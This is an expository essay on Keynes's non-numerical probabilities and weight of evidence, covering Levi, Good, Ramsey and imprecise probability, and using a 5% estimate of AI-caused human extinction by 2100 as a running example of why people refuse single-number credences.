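# Weight of Evidence and Non-Numerical Probabilities as Reasons to Refuse Single-Number Estimates

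## What a single-number probability claims and how it can be refused

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, usually written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayesianism, the dominant theory of rational belief under uncertainty, represents a person's beliefs by assigning one such number to each claim. A minority of theorists think a single number is sometimes the wrong way to represent a belief. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that the amount of evidence behind a probability is separate from its size. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley later developed theories that replace the single number with a set of probabilities or a pair of lower and upper values. These are called theories of imprecise probability.

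The disagreement matters most for events with no record of similar cases. Suppose somebody is asked how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction by 2100 and answers "5%". That answer is a point estimate, a probability given as one number. It could express the speaker's confidence, or a claim about how strongly the available evidence supports the prediction. These can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out, in discussing the philosopher Timothy Williamson, that everyone may be irrationally certain of a hypothesis even when the evidence is strongly against it.

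### What the answer "5%" involves

Credences must obey the rules of probability. No probability is below 0, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Each face of a fair die has probability 1/6, for example, so an even number has probability 3/6. Someone who gives a 5% probability to AI causing extinction by 2100 must therefore give 95% to its not doing so. If they give 2% to its happening before 2060, they must give exactly 3% to its happening from 2060 to 2100. They must also give at least 5% to extinction from any cause by 2100.

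The classical way to give the number a meaning is through betting. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if AI causes human extinction by 2100 and nothing otherwise. For a person with a credence of 5%, the ticket's probability-weighted average payoff is 0.05 × £1 + 0.95 × £0, or 5p. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reversed this reasoning by defining a person's probability as the rate at which they would exchange such a ticket for a sure sum, whether buying or selling. On this betting interpretation, having a credence of 5% means being willing to buy the ticket for up to 5p and to sell it for 5p or more.

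Betting also supplies a well-known argument for the rules of probability. Suppose a person gives 5% to extinction by AI but only 90% to its not happening. A bookmaker can buy a ticket on each outcome from this person, for 5p and 90p. Exactly one ticket will win and pay £1, so the person is certain to lose 5p. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. The Cambridge philosopher F. P. Ramsey noted in the 1920s that anyone whose betting prices break the rules is open to a Dutch book. Keeping the rules prevents this, and philosophers call credences that keep them coherent.

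The betting interpretation has serious faults as a definition. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls it indefensible, partly because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and partly because placing a bet can change what one is betting on. For example, someone who is sure they will buy no bets today should not pay even 10p for a ticket that pays £1 if they buy none, because buying the ticket would make it lose. Extinction adds another difficulty, since nobody would be left to collect the winnings. Even so, a man in the UK placed a bet during the solar eclipse of 11 August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.

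Betting on survival doesn't reveal a person's credence either. If both sides settle up in 2100, and money is worthless after extinction, a person should pay anything up to £1 for a ticket that pays £1 if humanity survives, whatever their credence. The usual response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, is to ask which odds a person considers fair to both sides, whether or not anybody bets. "5%" then means that the person thinks odds of 19 to 1 against extinction favour neither side.

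A single-number probability also commits its holder to a comparison with every other probability. Someone who puts the probability of extinction by AI at 5% must hold that it is less likely than four heads in a row from a fair coin (6.25%) and more likely than five (about 3.1%). Those comparisons may seem reasonable, but the same person must also hold that extinction is less likely than drawing a winner from 100,000 lottery tickets of which 5,001 win, and it is hard to see what could justify that judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) raises the same worry about climate when it asks why the right credence that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 and not 0.75001. People often round their answers, which may explain the choice of 5%, but rounding presupposes an unrounded number, and part of the dispute is whether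 there always is one.

The remaining commitments concern what the number is used for. One use is learning from evidence. The conditional probability of a claim given some evidence is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the evidence. For example, the probability that a fair die shows a 1, given that it landed odd, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. In the Bayesian account, updating means adopting the old conditional probability as the new credence, so a person who learns only that the die landed odd moves from 1/6 to 1/3. Now suppose that the person who said 5% also gives 50% to humans building AI by 2100 that outperforms them at everything, and thinks extinction by AI is impossible without such AI. If this person learns only that such AI will be built by 2100, they must move to 10%, which is 5% divided by 50%.

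Single-number probabilities are also used to choose between options. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% probability of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and raising the probability to just 5.001% adds another 80,000.

In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person worth £10,000 faces a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would cost £9,000, and a bank offers full cover for £1,000. The expected loss is only £450, so the bank profits on average, but the customer may benefit too. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same to the customer, as the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed, then going uninsured is about as good as having £8,900 for certain, while insurance leaves £9,000 for certain. On the same assumptions, insurance stops being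 worthwhile once the probability falls below about 4.6%. A single-number probability is therefore enough to decide whether to insure. Someone who will only say "between 3% and 8%" needs some further rule for choosing, because that range includes values on both sides of 4.6%.

### Four reasons for refusing to give a number

People can refuse to give a single-number probability, such as 5%, for different reasons. They may think the evidence supports no number. They may accept a number but think it rests on too little evidence. They may have a number in mind, in some sense, but be unable to report it exactly. Or they may think a number is possible in principle but that nobody has justified the ones proposed. These reasons are easy to confuse because people express all of them by saying "you can't put a number on that".

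**The evidence supports no number.** This is the most radical complaint. Keynes made it about some probabilities, which he understood as relations between evidence and a conclusion. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) made a related claim about rational belief. He argued that a person may refuse to give a number because of a clear-headed judgment that any definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. He said explicitly that such a refusal does not stem from human weakness, and that even superhumans ought sometimes to lack an exact credence.

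If this complaint is right about AI extinction, asking the person to think harder will produce either no number or a meaningless one. On this view, an honest answer for now would be a bare comparison ("less likely than four heads in a row"), a set of probabilities, or an open refusal to give any probability. Further evidence might one day support a number.

**The number rests on too little evidence.** Someone who makes this complaint can agree that 5% is the best single figure on present evidence, but object that the figure doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* retells a tennis example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In one match, you know that the two players are about equally good. In another, you have never heard of either. You would naturally give each player a 50% chance in both matches, even though you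 know far more about the first match. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. Weight is separate from the balance of the evidence, which is how far the evidence favours a claim over its denial.

The obvious remedy here is to collect more evidence, and the next best is to report how much evidence there is alongside the number. More evidence may not change the number. After watching the two unknown players train for a week, you might conclude that they are evenly matched and stay at 50%, but with much better grounds.

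**The person cannot report the number exactly.** This idea, known as the "black box", comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) starts from comparisons, such as a stronger belief that it will rain tomorrow than that the roof will fall in, without first assuming that degrees of belief have numerical measures. It defines a theory of probability as a fixed method for getting new comparisons from old ones.

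Suppose you judge extinction by AI to be less likely than four heads in a row. The rules of probability then commit you to judging it more likely that AI will not cause extinction than that four tosses will include at least one tail. If you also judge extinction by AI to be more likely than five heads in a row, you have placed its probability between about 3.1% and 6.25% without naming a figure.

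Good himself seems to have used "black box" to mean this machinery that turns some judgments into others. An index to his works lists the phrase as another name for what his book calls the abstract theory. Levi and others use it for a stronger idea, that the box contains one exact probability that its owner cannot read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear whether Good believed in such a hidden number or merely found it useful for calculation. The stronger idea is still the one that matters here, because it makes a range of 3% to 6% a set of guesses at one true value, like a thermometer reading with a margin of error.

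The remedy for a hidden number is better measurement. A questioner can offer finer comparisons with coins and lotteries to narrow the bounds, or the person can round the answer and say so. The bounds themselves will probably remain imprecise. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, considered the ends of such intervals too arbitrary. He preferred to use a bell curve for the logarithm of the odds, which a person sets by judging its quartiles. For example, quartiles of 3% and 8% give a curve centred on about 5%.

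Someone who has a single credence but doesn't know what it is may say something like "3% to 6%", and so may someone who has no single credence. Levi's point is that they differ in what they may rationally do. Suppose you decline to buy the £1 extinction ticket at 4p and, on another occasion, decline to sell it at 7p. If you have a single credence, at least one refusal is a mistake, because refusing to buy at 4p makes sense only if your credence is 4% or less, and refusing to sell at 7p only if it is 7% or more. Even if you don't know your credence, you should make your best estimate of it and use that estimate both times. If you have no single credence, you may be able to refuse both deals without making a mistake.

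**Nobody has justified the proposed numbers.** Coherence is a weak test, because a credence of 5% in extinction by AI can be coherent, and so can 0.0001% or 95%, if the person's other credences fit. Bayesians in de Finetti's tradition require only coherence and proper updating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this permits states of mind "that we would normally call crazy", and gives the example of a person who is certain that the very sentence on the page rules the universe. So it is reasonable to ask where a number came from. A die's symmetry and a long record of throws support 1/6, but the objector may suspect that a probability of extinction by AI rests only on a feeling.

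Unlike the claim that the evidence supports no number, the objection that no one has justified an estimate allows that someone might still do so. Someone defending the estimate could offer a model whose assumptions others can inspect, a relevant frequency, or a record of accurate forecasts on comparable questions. Until then, the objector can reasonably decline to adopt the estimate.

Levi documented a case in which these complaints were confused. The statisticians R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman objected that it is arbitrary to give a hypothesis a definite probability without knowing the relevant statistical frequencies or chances. According to Levi, Bayesians deflected the objection by treating it as an admission that people do not know their own exact credences, which is a much easier problem because better questioning might solve it. But Fisher and Neyman were asking what justifies an exact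 number, and measuring someone's opinion more accurately does not answer that. The same confusion can arise with estimates of the probability of AI extinction. If a critic asks what supports "5%" and is told "somewhere between 3% and 8%", the critic can still ask what supports the 3% and the 8%.

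## Keynes on probabilities without numbers or order

Keynes thought that evidence supports one number over another only in special cases. Anyone who asks what supports "5%" assumes that the case is one of these. He made three claims of increasing strength in Chapter III of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The first is that some probabilities have no numerical value. The second is that new evidence can raise a probability without raising it by any definite amount. The third is that some pairs of probabilities are incomparable, meaning that neither is greater and they are not equal.

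### Probability as a relation to evidence

For Keynes, a probability is a logical relation, written a/h, between a conclusion a and some stated evidence h. In a valid deductive argument the evidence guarantees the conclusion, and Keynes extended logic to arguments in which the evidence gives only partial support. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, uses the example of a card picked at random from a normal pack. Relative to that evidence, the probability that it is the ace of spades is 1/52. The relation holds whether or not the evidence is true, just as an argument can be valid when its premises are false.

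A conclusion therefore has a probability only relative to some evidence. The philosopher C. D. Broad illustrated this in *Critical Notices* (1922), his review of the book for the journal *Mind*. If you know only that a man has just swallowed arsenic, he will very probably be dead within half an hour. If you then learn that he has also taken an emetic, which makes him vomit, his death becomes much less probable. The second probability does not correct the first, because each relates the conclusion to different evidence. Keynes discussed separately, under the heading of weight, why people prefer to rely on the fuller evidence.

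A probability in this sense determines what credence a person with that evidence ought to have, but it is not itself a credence. It also differs from the conditional probability of modern textbooks, which is one number divided by another. Keynes treated a/h as basic and did not assume it was a number.

### Probabilities without numbers

The usual view at the time was that every probability has a number, even if nobody can find it. Keynes quoted the mathematician W. F. Donkin, who wrote in 1851 that it would be very hard to calculate the energy of motion of all the particles in a human body, yet nobody doubts that the figure exists. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan argued that whenever one thing can be greater than another, it must make sense to call it twice or three times as great. Keynes replied that things can have an order without measurable differences. Geologists can rank minerals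 by which scratches which, but they can't conclude from the ranking alone that one mineral is twice as hard as another.

Keynes next considered people who do put numbers on unusual risks. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would insure against almost anything. On 23 August 1912 they were quoting rates of 60% for cover against Woodrow Wilson winning the US presidential election, 30% for William Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. These rates are incoherent as probabilities, since only one man could win and they add up to 110%, but they make sense as prices. A broker who sold £100 of cover on each candidate would collect £110 and pay out no more than £100.

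Dividing each figure by 1.1 would make them add up to 100% and give Wilson about 55%. But the rates also depended on demand. If unusually many people wanted cover against a Wilson victory, brokers would raise that rate to protect their profit, even though the evidence about the election hadn't changed.

Keynes conceded that these prices carry some information. An underwriter wants a premium that exceeds the risk, so a willingness to insure at 60% suggests a probability below 60%. He accepted that many probabilities are greater or less than some number in this way, but denied that they must therefore equal a number. Walley later treated selling prices as upper probabilities.

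Insurance rates for the *Waratah*, a ship that had disappeared in South African waters, seemed to Keynes even more arbitrary. Underwriters were quoting daily rates for taking over the risk from the ship's original insurers. The rates rose as time passed and fell when ships went to search for it. They rose when searchers found unidentified wreckage, then fell when people remembered that a disabled vessel had once drifted for two months in similar circumstances. Keynes gives quotes of 75%, 83% and 78% from different days. The evidence explains why the rate rose or fell each time, but it is hard to see how it could justify 83% rather than 80%.

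Judges face the same problem when they have to value a lost chance. In one case Keynes cites, a racehorse breeder had a contract for a stallion to serve one of his mares, but its owner sold it abroad. The breeder claimed 700 guineas in lost profit. The judge thought the profit depended on too many uncertain events, such as the mare being fertile and the foal being born healthy, and awarded one shilling.

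In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), a woman entered a newspaper beauty contest that attracted 6,000 photographs. Readers' votes reduced the field to 50, from whom Seymour Hicks was to choose 12 winners. She was a finalist but did not get a reasonable opportunity to attend the selection, and a jury awarded her £100. On appeal, the defence argued that her chance depended on Hicks's personal taste and that nobody could calculate it. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams disagreed. He said that with 12 prizes and about 50 finalists, the average chance was about one in four, and that the jury was entitled to assess the damages.

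Keynes thought this was rough justice, because 12/50 was not the probability on all the evidence. The claimant had come first in her district, and since there were fewer than 50 districts, some finalists had not come first in theirs. That made her chance better than theirs, but nobody could say by how much. Evidence about the kind of beauty Hicks preferred would also have been relevant. The court could reach an exact figure of 24% only by ignoring these things.

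Changes in probability can be just as hard to measure. If a thunderstorm breaks while you are out walking, you become less likely to get home alive, but the probability may not fall by any definite amount. Statistics on deaths by lightning might supply a figure, but if you don't know them, they are not part of your evidence and cannot affect the probability you started with. Similarly, an art historian who finds a painter's characteristic marks on a picture has more reason to attribute it to that painter, but cannot say the marks make the attribution two or three times as probable.

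Scientific generalisations raise the same difficulty. Three varied experiments support a generalisation better than two, but Keynes saw no principle for putting a number on the improvement. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had proposed one, the rule of succession, which Keynes describes as giving a generalisation based on n instances a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Keynes thought it absurd that a single instance could give a general law a probability of 2/3.

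Someone who believes that every probability has a number can accept all these examples and say that nobody knows the exact values. Keynes asked what could make such a value unknown, and ruled out a lack of evidence. Travellers who have never seen the accident statistics may say that they don't know the probability of dying on a railway journey. When they look up the figures, they get a new probability, relative to the new evidence, but don't discover what the probability was on the old evidence.

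The value could instead be unknown because people lack the skill to work it out. Keynes agreed that people can fail to see what their evidence supports, sometimes through stupidity. But he held that rational degrees of belief depend on reasoning that humans can carry out. A number that nobody could derive from the evidence would not help anyone decide what to believe.

If there is no hidden number, then these cases have either no probability or a probability without a number. Keynes thought the choice was partly a matter of definition. He preferred to use the word "probability" broadly enough to include these cases, because it would be hard to maintain that the evidence in his examples had no logical bearing on the conclusion. Broad noted that this view is much more radical than saying that every probability is measurable in theory but usually too difficult to measure in practice.

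### Probabilities without an order

Some probabilities may have no numerical value but still have a clear order. For example, you are less likely to get home safely once a thunderstorm has begun than before it began. Keynes's strongest claim is that some pairs of probabilities have no order at all. He imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. One set contains more experiments, another varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a generalisation that is wider in scope. He could see no answer to the question of which generalisation is most probable, because nothing determines how much extra variety makes up for fewer experiments.

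Keynes denied that we can always say whether a conclusion is more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not, though some people had suggested to him that we can. Suppose you are about to go for a walk and the barometer is high, which suggests dry weather, but the clouds are black. He thought that in some such cases none of the three is true of rain. Whether to take an umbrella is then arbitrary, and it is rational to decide on a whim and "waste no time on the debate".

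If the probabilities of rain and no rain cannot be compared, it does not follow that each is 50%. The small-improvement test shows why incomparable does not mean equal. If two probabilities are equal, a slight increase in one must make it greater than the other, but if they are incomparable, it need not.

Keynes did not set out this test, but his theory supports it, since he held that adding a favourable fact to the evidence for a conclusion raises its probability. Suppose generalisation A rests on many similar experiments and generalisation B on fewer but more varied ones, and neither seems more probable. If A and B were equally probable, one more successful experiment for A would make A more probable than B. Yet you would probably find them just as hard to rank as before. If they really do still have no order, they cannot have been equal to begin with.

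The umbrella case works the same way. If rain were exactly as likely as not, a tiny fall in the barometer would make it more likely than not, but you may reasonably feel that such a fall doesn't settle whether rain is more likely than not.

The test will not convince someone who believes in hidden numbers. They can say that A was slightly less probable than B all along and the extra experiment did not close the gap, or that A is now slightly ahead but you cannot tell. The test shows that being unable to rank two probabilities is different from judging them equal. To show that the two probabilities have no order, Keynes also needs his argument against hidden numbers.

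The rule that Keynes named the Principle of Indifference assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour one of them. If every pair of probabilities had to be either equal or unequal, having no reason to think two of them unequal would seem to leave only equality. That inference fails if some pairs are incomparable.

The rule also leads to contradictions. Suppose you know nothing about the colour of a book. If you give 1/2 to its being red because you have no reason to favour "red" or "not red", you must also give 1/2 to its being black and 1/2 to its being blue, which is impossible. Keynes kept the rule only for alternatives that have the same form, that do not divide into smaller alternatives of that form, and on which the evidence bears in the same way, such as the cards in a well-shuffled pack.

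Keynes credited several of these criticisms to a book that the German physiologist Johannes von Kries published in 1886. One example he borrowed concerns a substance whose specific volume (volume per unit of mass) is between 1 and 3. By the Principle of Indifference, the specific volume is as likely to be between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. Density is 1 divided by specific volume, so it is between 1/3 and 1, and by the same principle it is as likely to be below 2/3 as above it. A density of 2/3 corresponds to a specific volume of 1.5, so the specific volume must be as likely to be below 1.5 as above it, which contradicts the first result. Guido Fioretti argues in *Von Kries and the Other "German Logicians"* (2001) that non-numerical probabilities also go back to von Kries, along with many of Keynes's other well-known ideas about uncertainty.

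### The diagram of paths

Keynes explained these failures of comparison by defining "more probable" in terms of position on an ordered series, which he called a path. One probability is greater than another if it lies between the other and certainty on the same path. There can be many paths, all running from impossibility to certainty, and two probabilities on unconnected paths cannot be ranked.

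Keynes compared probability to similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather is more like one in blue morocco than one in blue calf, and more like one in red calf than one in blue calf. But there may be no answer to whether it is more like the blue morocco book, which shares its leather, or the red calf book, which shares its colour.

In Keynes's diagram, O stands for impossibility and I for certainty. Numerical probabilities, including one marked A, lie on a straight line between them. Non-numerical probabilities lie on other lines that curve from O to I, and some of these lines meet. One probability is greater than another if you can get from the first to the second by moving along the lines, always heading towards O.

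The points V and Z are both less than W, and W is less than both X and Y. But V and Z cannot be compared with each other, and neither can X and Y. For instance, W could be the probability of a generalisation after a few experiments, X its probability after several more experiments of the same kind, and Y its probability after one experiment of a new kind instead. Either addition raises the probability above W, but we cannot say which of X and Y is greater, or that they are equal. Another point, U, is on a separate path and cannot be compared with any of the other five.

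The diagram also ranks some non-numerical probabilities against numerical ones. V has no numerical value but is less than A, which has one. X and Y cannot be compared with A. Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

According to Broad's review, two probabilities can be compared directly in two cases. In the first, the evidence is the same and one conclusion contains the other, so "rain and wind" cannot be more probable than "rain". In the second, the conclusion is the same and one body of evidence contains the other plus something relevant. All other comparisons depend on chains of these. For example, V is less than Y because V is less than W and W is less than Y.

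### Numerical limits

Keynes thought a probability without a number could still be useful, and in Chapter XV he explained how exact numbers arise and how to set limits when they don't. An exact number usually requires a set of equally probable alternatives, exactly one of which is true. With 52 equally probable cards, for example, each has a probability of 1/52. More evidence tends to make the alternatives unequal, because it is more likely to include something that favours one of them. Exact numbers should therefore be rare in ordinary reasoning, and a probability that has one can lose it when new evidence is added.

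Limits on a probability are easier to find than an exact value. Charles Darwin said of a conversation with the geologist Charles Lyell that being right on nearly all points was no more likely than getting heads twenty times running. That puts an upper limit of about one in a million on a probability that, in Keynes's view, has no number. Keynes also allowed limits that are not numerical. For example, the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow can serve as a standard of practical certainty even if it has no exact value.

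Arithmetic can supply limits too. Suppose rain tomorrow has a probability of 70% and strong wind has a probability of 60%, but you don't know how they are related. The probability of both is at most 60%, since both cannot be more probable than wind alone. The probability of rain without wind is at most 40%, the probability of no wind, so the probability of rain with wind is at least 70% − 40%, or 30%. In Keynes's notation, the probability of x and y together lies between x/h + y/h − 1 and the smaller of x/h and y/h. If the two events were independent, multiplication would give 42%, but Keynes complained that people often assume independence too lightly.

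Results like "between 30% and 60%" have led some scholars to conclude that Keynes's non-numerical probabilities were intervals. Zappia (2021), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 years*, defends a version of this reading. He points out that Keynes adapted his method of approximation from the logician George Boole, and that the method produces intervals that could represent non-numerical probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar reading by Brian Weatherson, who notes that intervals or sets of probability functions naturally produce the incomparability Keynes described. It adds that Keynes's view of such models is unclear, since he was describing logical relations and not strengths of belief.

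Keynes's text better supports the idea that a non-numerical probability has numerical limits than the idea that it is an interval. He warned that because people place a probability between two numbers, they "come to believe" that it must have a number of its own. He also allowed comparisons that intervals cannot represent. Suppose all you can say about a generalisation, both before and after one more successful experiment, is that its probability lies between 10% and 90%. The interval is the same, but for Keynes the probability has risen. A set of probability functions can represent the rise, because every function in the set may give the generalisation a higher value after the experiment.

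The American mathematician Bernard Koopman gave axioms for comparative probability in 1940. They start with judgments that one conclusion, given some evidence, is no more probable than another conclusion, given the same or different evidence. They do not require every pair to be comparable. Koopman derived numerical probabilities from comparisons with equally probable alternatives, such as the tickets in a fair lottery.

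These comparisons place a probability between two limits, much as comparing extinction by AI with runs of heads did. The probability has an ordinary numerical value if finer comparisons bring the limits together, but the gap remains if no finer comparison is possible. Zappia reports that the economist Daniel Ellsberg believed Keynes had inspired both Koopman and Good.

### Ramsey's objections

Frank Ramsey attended Keynes's economics lectures as an undergraduate and discussed the *Treatise* with him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. He published his first criticisms in a short review, *Mr Keynes on Probability* (Ramsey 1922), which attacked Keynes's assumption that a probability relation holds between any two self-consistent propositions. Ramsey could see no such relation between "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general", and he thought Keynes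 had mistaken the absence of a probability for a non-numerical probability.

This is a good objection to the assumption, but it does not apply to Keynes's main examples, because black clouds are plainly relevant to rain and wreckage is relevant to the fate of a missing ship. In 1922 Ramsey himself showed that Keynes's restrictions on the Principle of Indifference do not remove the contradiction about volume and density. He concluded that there is no probability at all in such cases, so he was not claiming that evidence always yields a number.

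Ramsey also objected in the review that probabilities might have numbers, or an order, that people cannot see because their logical insight is imperfect. Keynes had tried to exclude this by making probability relative to human reasoning. Ramsey compared him to a surveyor who is afraid of misjudging the heights of mountains and so declares that height is relative to surveyors' instruments. When the surveyor comes to a mountain hidden in mist, he gives it "a non-numerical height" because he cannot see whether it is taller than the others.

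Ramsey also argued that Keynes's caution has no stopping point. If the risk of error means that we may speak only of the probability we have reason to suppose is right, we could be wrong about our reasons too. We would then have to say that we have reason to suppose that we have reason to suppose it, and so on.

This weakens the step in which Keynes dismissed numbers that humans could never discover. If probability is a logical relation, its value should not depend on how clever people are. But the mountain comparison assumes what Keynes denied. We know what it would mean to measure a mountain, with or without mist. Keynes complained that nobody had suggested even an impractical method for measuring the probability that the *Waratah* was lost. The lack of a method puts the burden of proof on those who say there is a number, though it does not prove that there is none.

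In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey went further and denied that these logical relations exist. He said he did not perceive them and suspected that others did not either, since people agree so little about which relation connects any two propositions. He thought nobody claims to be sure of the probability relation even between propositions as simple as "This is red" and "That is blue". In *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, Patrick Suppes observes that this argument is psychological, since it appeals to what Ramsey could or could not perceive. He adds that hardly anyone now defends Keynes's view of probability relations.

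A defender of Keynes can reply that "This is red" provides no obvious evidence about whether something else is blue, so it is a poor test of how well people judge evidence. If the evidence often supports no exact value, we should also expect people to disagree about exact values. But neither reply explains how anyone perceives probability relations, and Keynes had no better answer than direct insight.

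Ramsey proposed instead to study people's credences and measure them by the bets they would accept. Zappia explains that Ramsey used betting to argue that probabilities must be precise numbers. But betting yields a single number only if a person would buy and sell a bet at the same price. If you refuse both to buy the extinction ticket at 4p and to sell it at 7p, you may have no such price, and nobody can make a Dutch book against you by offering those deals.

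You could name a single price if you had to, just as you could decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. The price would show how you are willing to bet, but not that your evidence supports it. Keynes had already made this point about the underwriters at Lloyd's.

Later theorists in Ramsey's tradition insisted on complete comparisons for a more practical reason. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms became the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, considered allowing some options to be incomparable. Zappia quotes his guess that this would prove "a blind alley losing much in power" for little or no gain in realism. Savage acknowledged that Keynes and Koopman would object to one of his axioms because it ties comparisons too strictly to numbers.

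After Ramsey died, Keynes conceded part of Ramsey's case. The blog post *Keynes on Ramsey on Probability* (2014) reproduces a passage in which he accepted that Ramsey had shown that the calculus of probabilities is simply a set of rules. Zappia thinks it is hard to claim that Keynes still held his original logical theory by then. But Keynes did not give up non-numerical probabilities. In 1938 he told his correspondent Hugh Townshend that, on his theory, "the probabilities themselves, quite apart from their weight or value, are not numerical".

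## Keynes on the weight of evidence

In his letter to Townshend, Keynes treated the weight of a probability as separate from whether it has a number. He had introduced weight in Chapter VI of *A Treatise on Probability*, where he called the question "somewhat novel" and said he was unsure how much it mattered. Keynes held that new relevant evidence may raise, lower or leave unchanged the probability of a conclusion, but always adds weight because the conclusion then rests on more evidence.

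Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, gives the example of a forecast that tomorrow will not be windy, which makes wind less probable but adds to the weight of your evidence about wind. Keynes described the contrast metaphorically, saying that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference. This is only a metaphor because evidence does not come in equal units that can be added.

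Keynes knew of only two earlier writers who had raised the question, Alexius Meinong and A. Nitsche. Meinong raised it in a review of von Kries's book, and Fioretti's *John Maynard Keynes and Johannes von Kries* (1998) traces Keynes's idea to that book. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had also discussed the idea, with an example that Peden retells. A bag contains red and black beans in an unknown proportion. If half of a sample of 1,000 beans are red, you have much better grounds for thinking that half the beans in the bag are red than if you had drawn only two beans, one of each colour.

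### Comparing weights

Keynes wrote V(a/h) for the weight of the argument from evidence h to conclusion a. He thought that we can compare weights, like probabilities, only in some cases. The clearest case is one where the conclusion stays the same and the evidence grows. If h₁ is further evidence, V(a/hh₁) is greater than V(a/h), unless h₁ is irrelevant to a.

This rule needs a strict definition of "irrelevant". For example, learning that the barometer has risen and the clouds have darkened might leave rain as probable as before, because the two facts cancel out. Keynes still counted this evidence as relevant, and so as adding weight, because each fact bears on whether it will rain. Weight is lowest when you have no evidence about a conclusion beyond what its words mean.

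Another rule is that alternatives to which the Principle of Indifference applies, such as two cards in a well-shuffled pack, have equal weights as well as equal probabilities. But equal probabilities can have different weights, as in the two tennis matches.

A claim and its denial always have the same weight, because whatever brings you closer to proving the claim brings you just as much closer to disproving its denial. So a critic who says the evidence is too thin to support a 5% probability that AI will cause human extinction must also accept that it is too thin to support a 95% probability that AI won't.

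Keynes denied that a more complicated conclusion must have less weight. "Rain and wind" is further from proof than "rain", but it may be nearer to disproof. If your evidence shows that it cannot be both rainy and windy tomorrow but leaves open whether it will rain, it settles the question of "rain and wind", so the weight V is greater for "rain and wind" than for "rain".

Keynes also combined the rules to get results that common sense might not reach. Suppose exactly one of Ann, Bob and Carol will win a prize, and the Principle of Indifference makes Ann and Bob equally likely to win. "Ann wins" then has the same weight as "Bob wins". It also has the same weight as its denial, "Bob or Carol wins". So "Bob wins" has the same weight as "Bob or Carol wins", even though the second is more probable.

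### Why weight is not another probability

Keynes rejected the view that extra weight makes a probability more likely to be correct. He found something like this view in Nitsche, who thought that a probability approaches its true size as its weight grows. Keynes took probabilities to be relations to evidence, so a probability on fuller evidence does not correct the earlier one, and neither is more likely to be right, as in Broad's arsenic example.

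This reply depends on Keynes's own theory of probability. A larger sample usually brings an estimate of a physical quantity, such as the proportion of red beans in Peirce's bag, closer to the truth. Keynes accepted that, but he thought it concerned a different measure, which statisticians of his time called the probable error. The true value is as likely as not to lie within this distance of the most probable value, so when the probable error is small, the true value is probably close to the best estimate.

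More evidence usually shrinks the probable error, but Keynes gave an example where it grows. Suppose a quantity is 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and 1/20. The most probable value is 5, and there is a better than even chance (7/12) that the true value is within 1 of it. New evidence then shows that the quantity must be 5, 8 or 9, with probabilities of 7/16, 5/16 and 4/16. The most probable value is still 5, but the true value now has a less than even chance of being within 1 or 2 of it, and a better than even chance only of being within 3. The probable error has risen from about 1 to about 3.

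### Two urns with the same probability

Keynes's best-known example of weight involves two urns of black and white balls. The first holds equal numbers of each color. In the second, the proportion is unknown, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 from either urn, but the argument for 1/2 has more weight with the first urn.

Low weight therefore does not by itself prevent a probability from having a numerical value. The unknown urn has an exact probability based on little evidence, and Keynes wrote in Chapter XXVI that we have "a genuine probability" even when the evidence for it is slight. Conversely, a scientific generalisation may rest on hundreds of varied experiments, yet Keynes thought that its probability usually has no numerical value.

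A critic who says "we know too little to say 5%" has therefore not yet shown that no number is right. To show that, the critic could, for instance, argue that the evidence provides neither equally probable alternatives nor anything else from which to derive a number. In the case of the unknown urn, we can derive a number because black and white are equally probable, but the debate about extinction offers no obvious equivalent.

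### Whether weight should affect decisions

Keynes wanted weight to matter in practice but had trouble saying how. He began with a maxim of the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, that people should take into account all the information they have. In Keynes's terms, this means relying on the probability with the greatest weight available. He added a maxim from the philosopher John Locke, that people should get all the information they can. But at some point, more information is not worth the trouble, and Keynes could find no principle for deciding when to stop. He called this "a very confusing problem" and doubted whether weight had much practical significance.

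When the probabilities are exact, Bayesians recommend gathering evidence as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose you will win £10 if you correctly guess the colour of the next ball drawn from a large urn. Before guessing, you can pay to see some draws, with each ball returned afterwards. If you already know that half the balls are white, seeing draws is worth nothing, because your chance of guessing correctly stays at 1/2.

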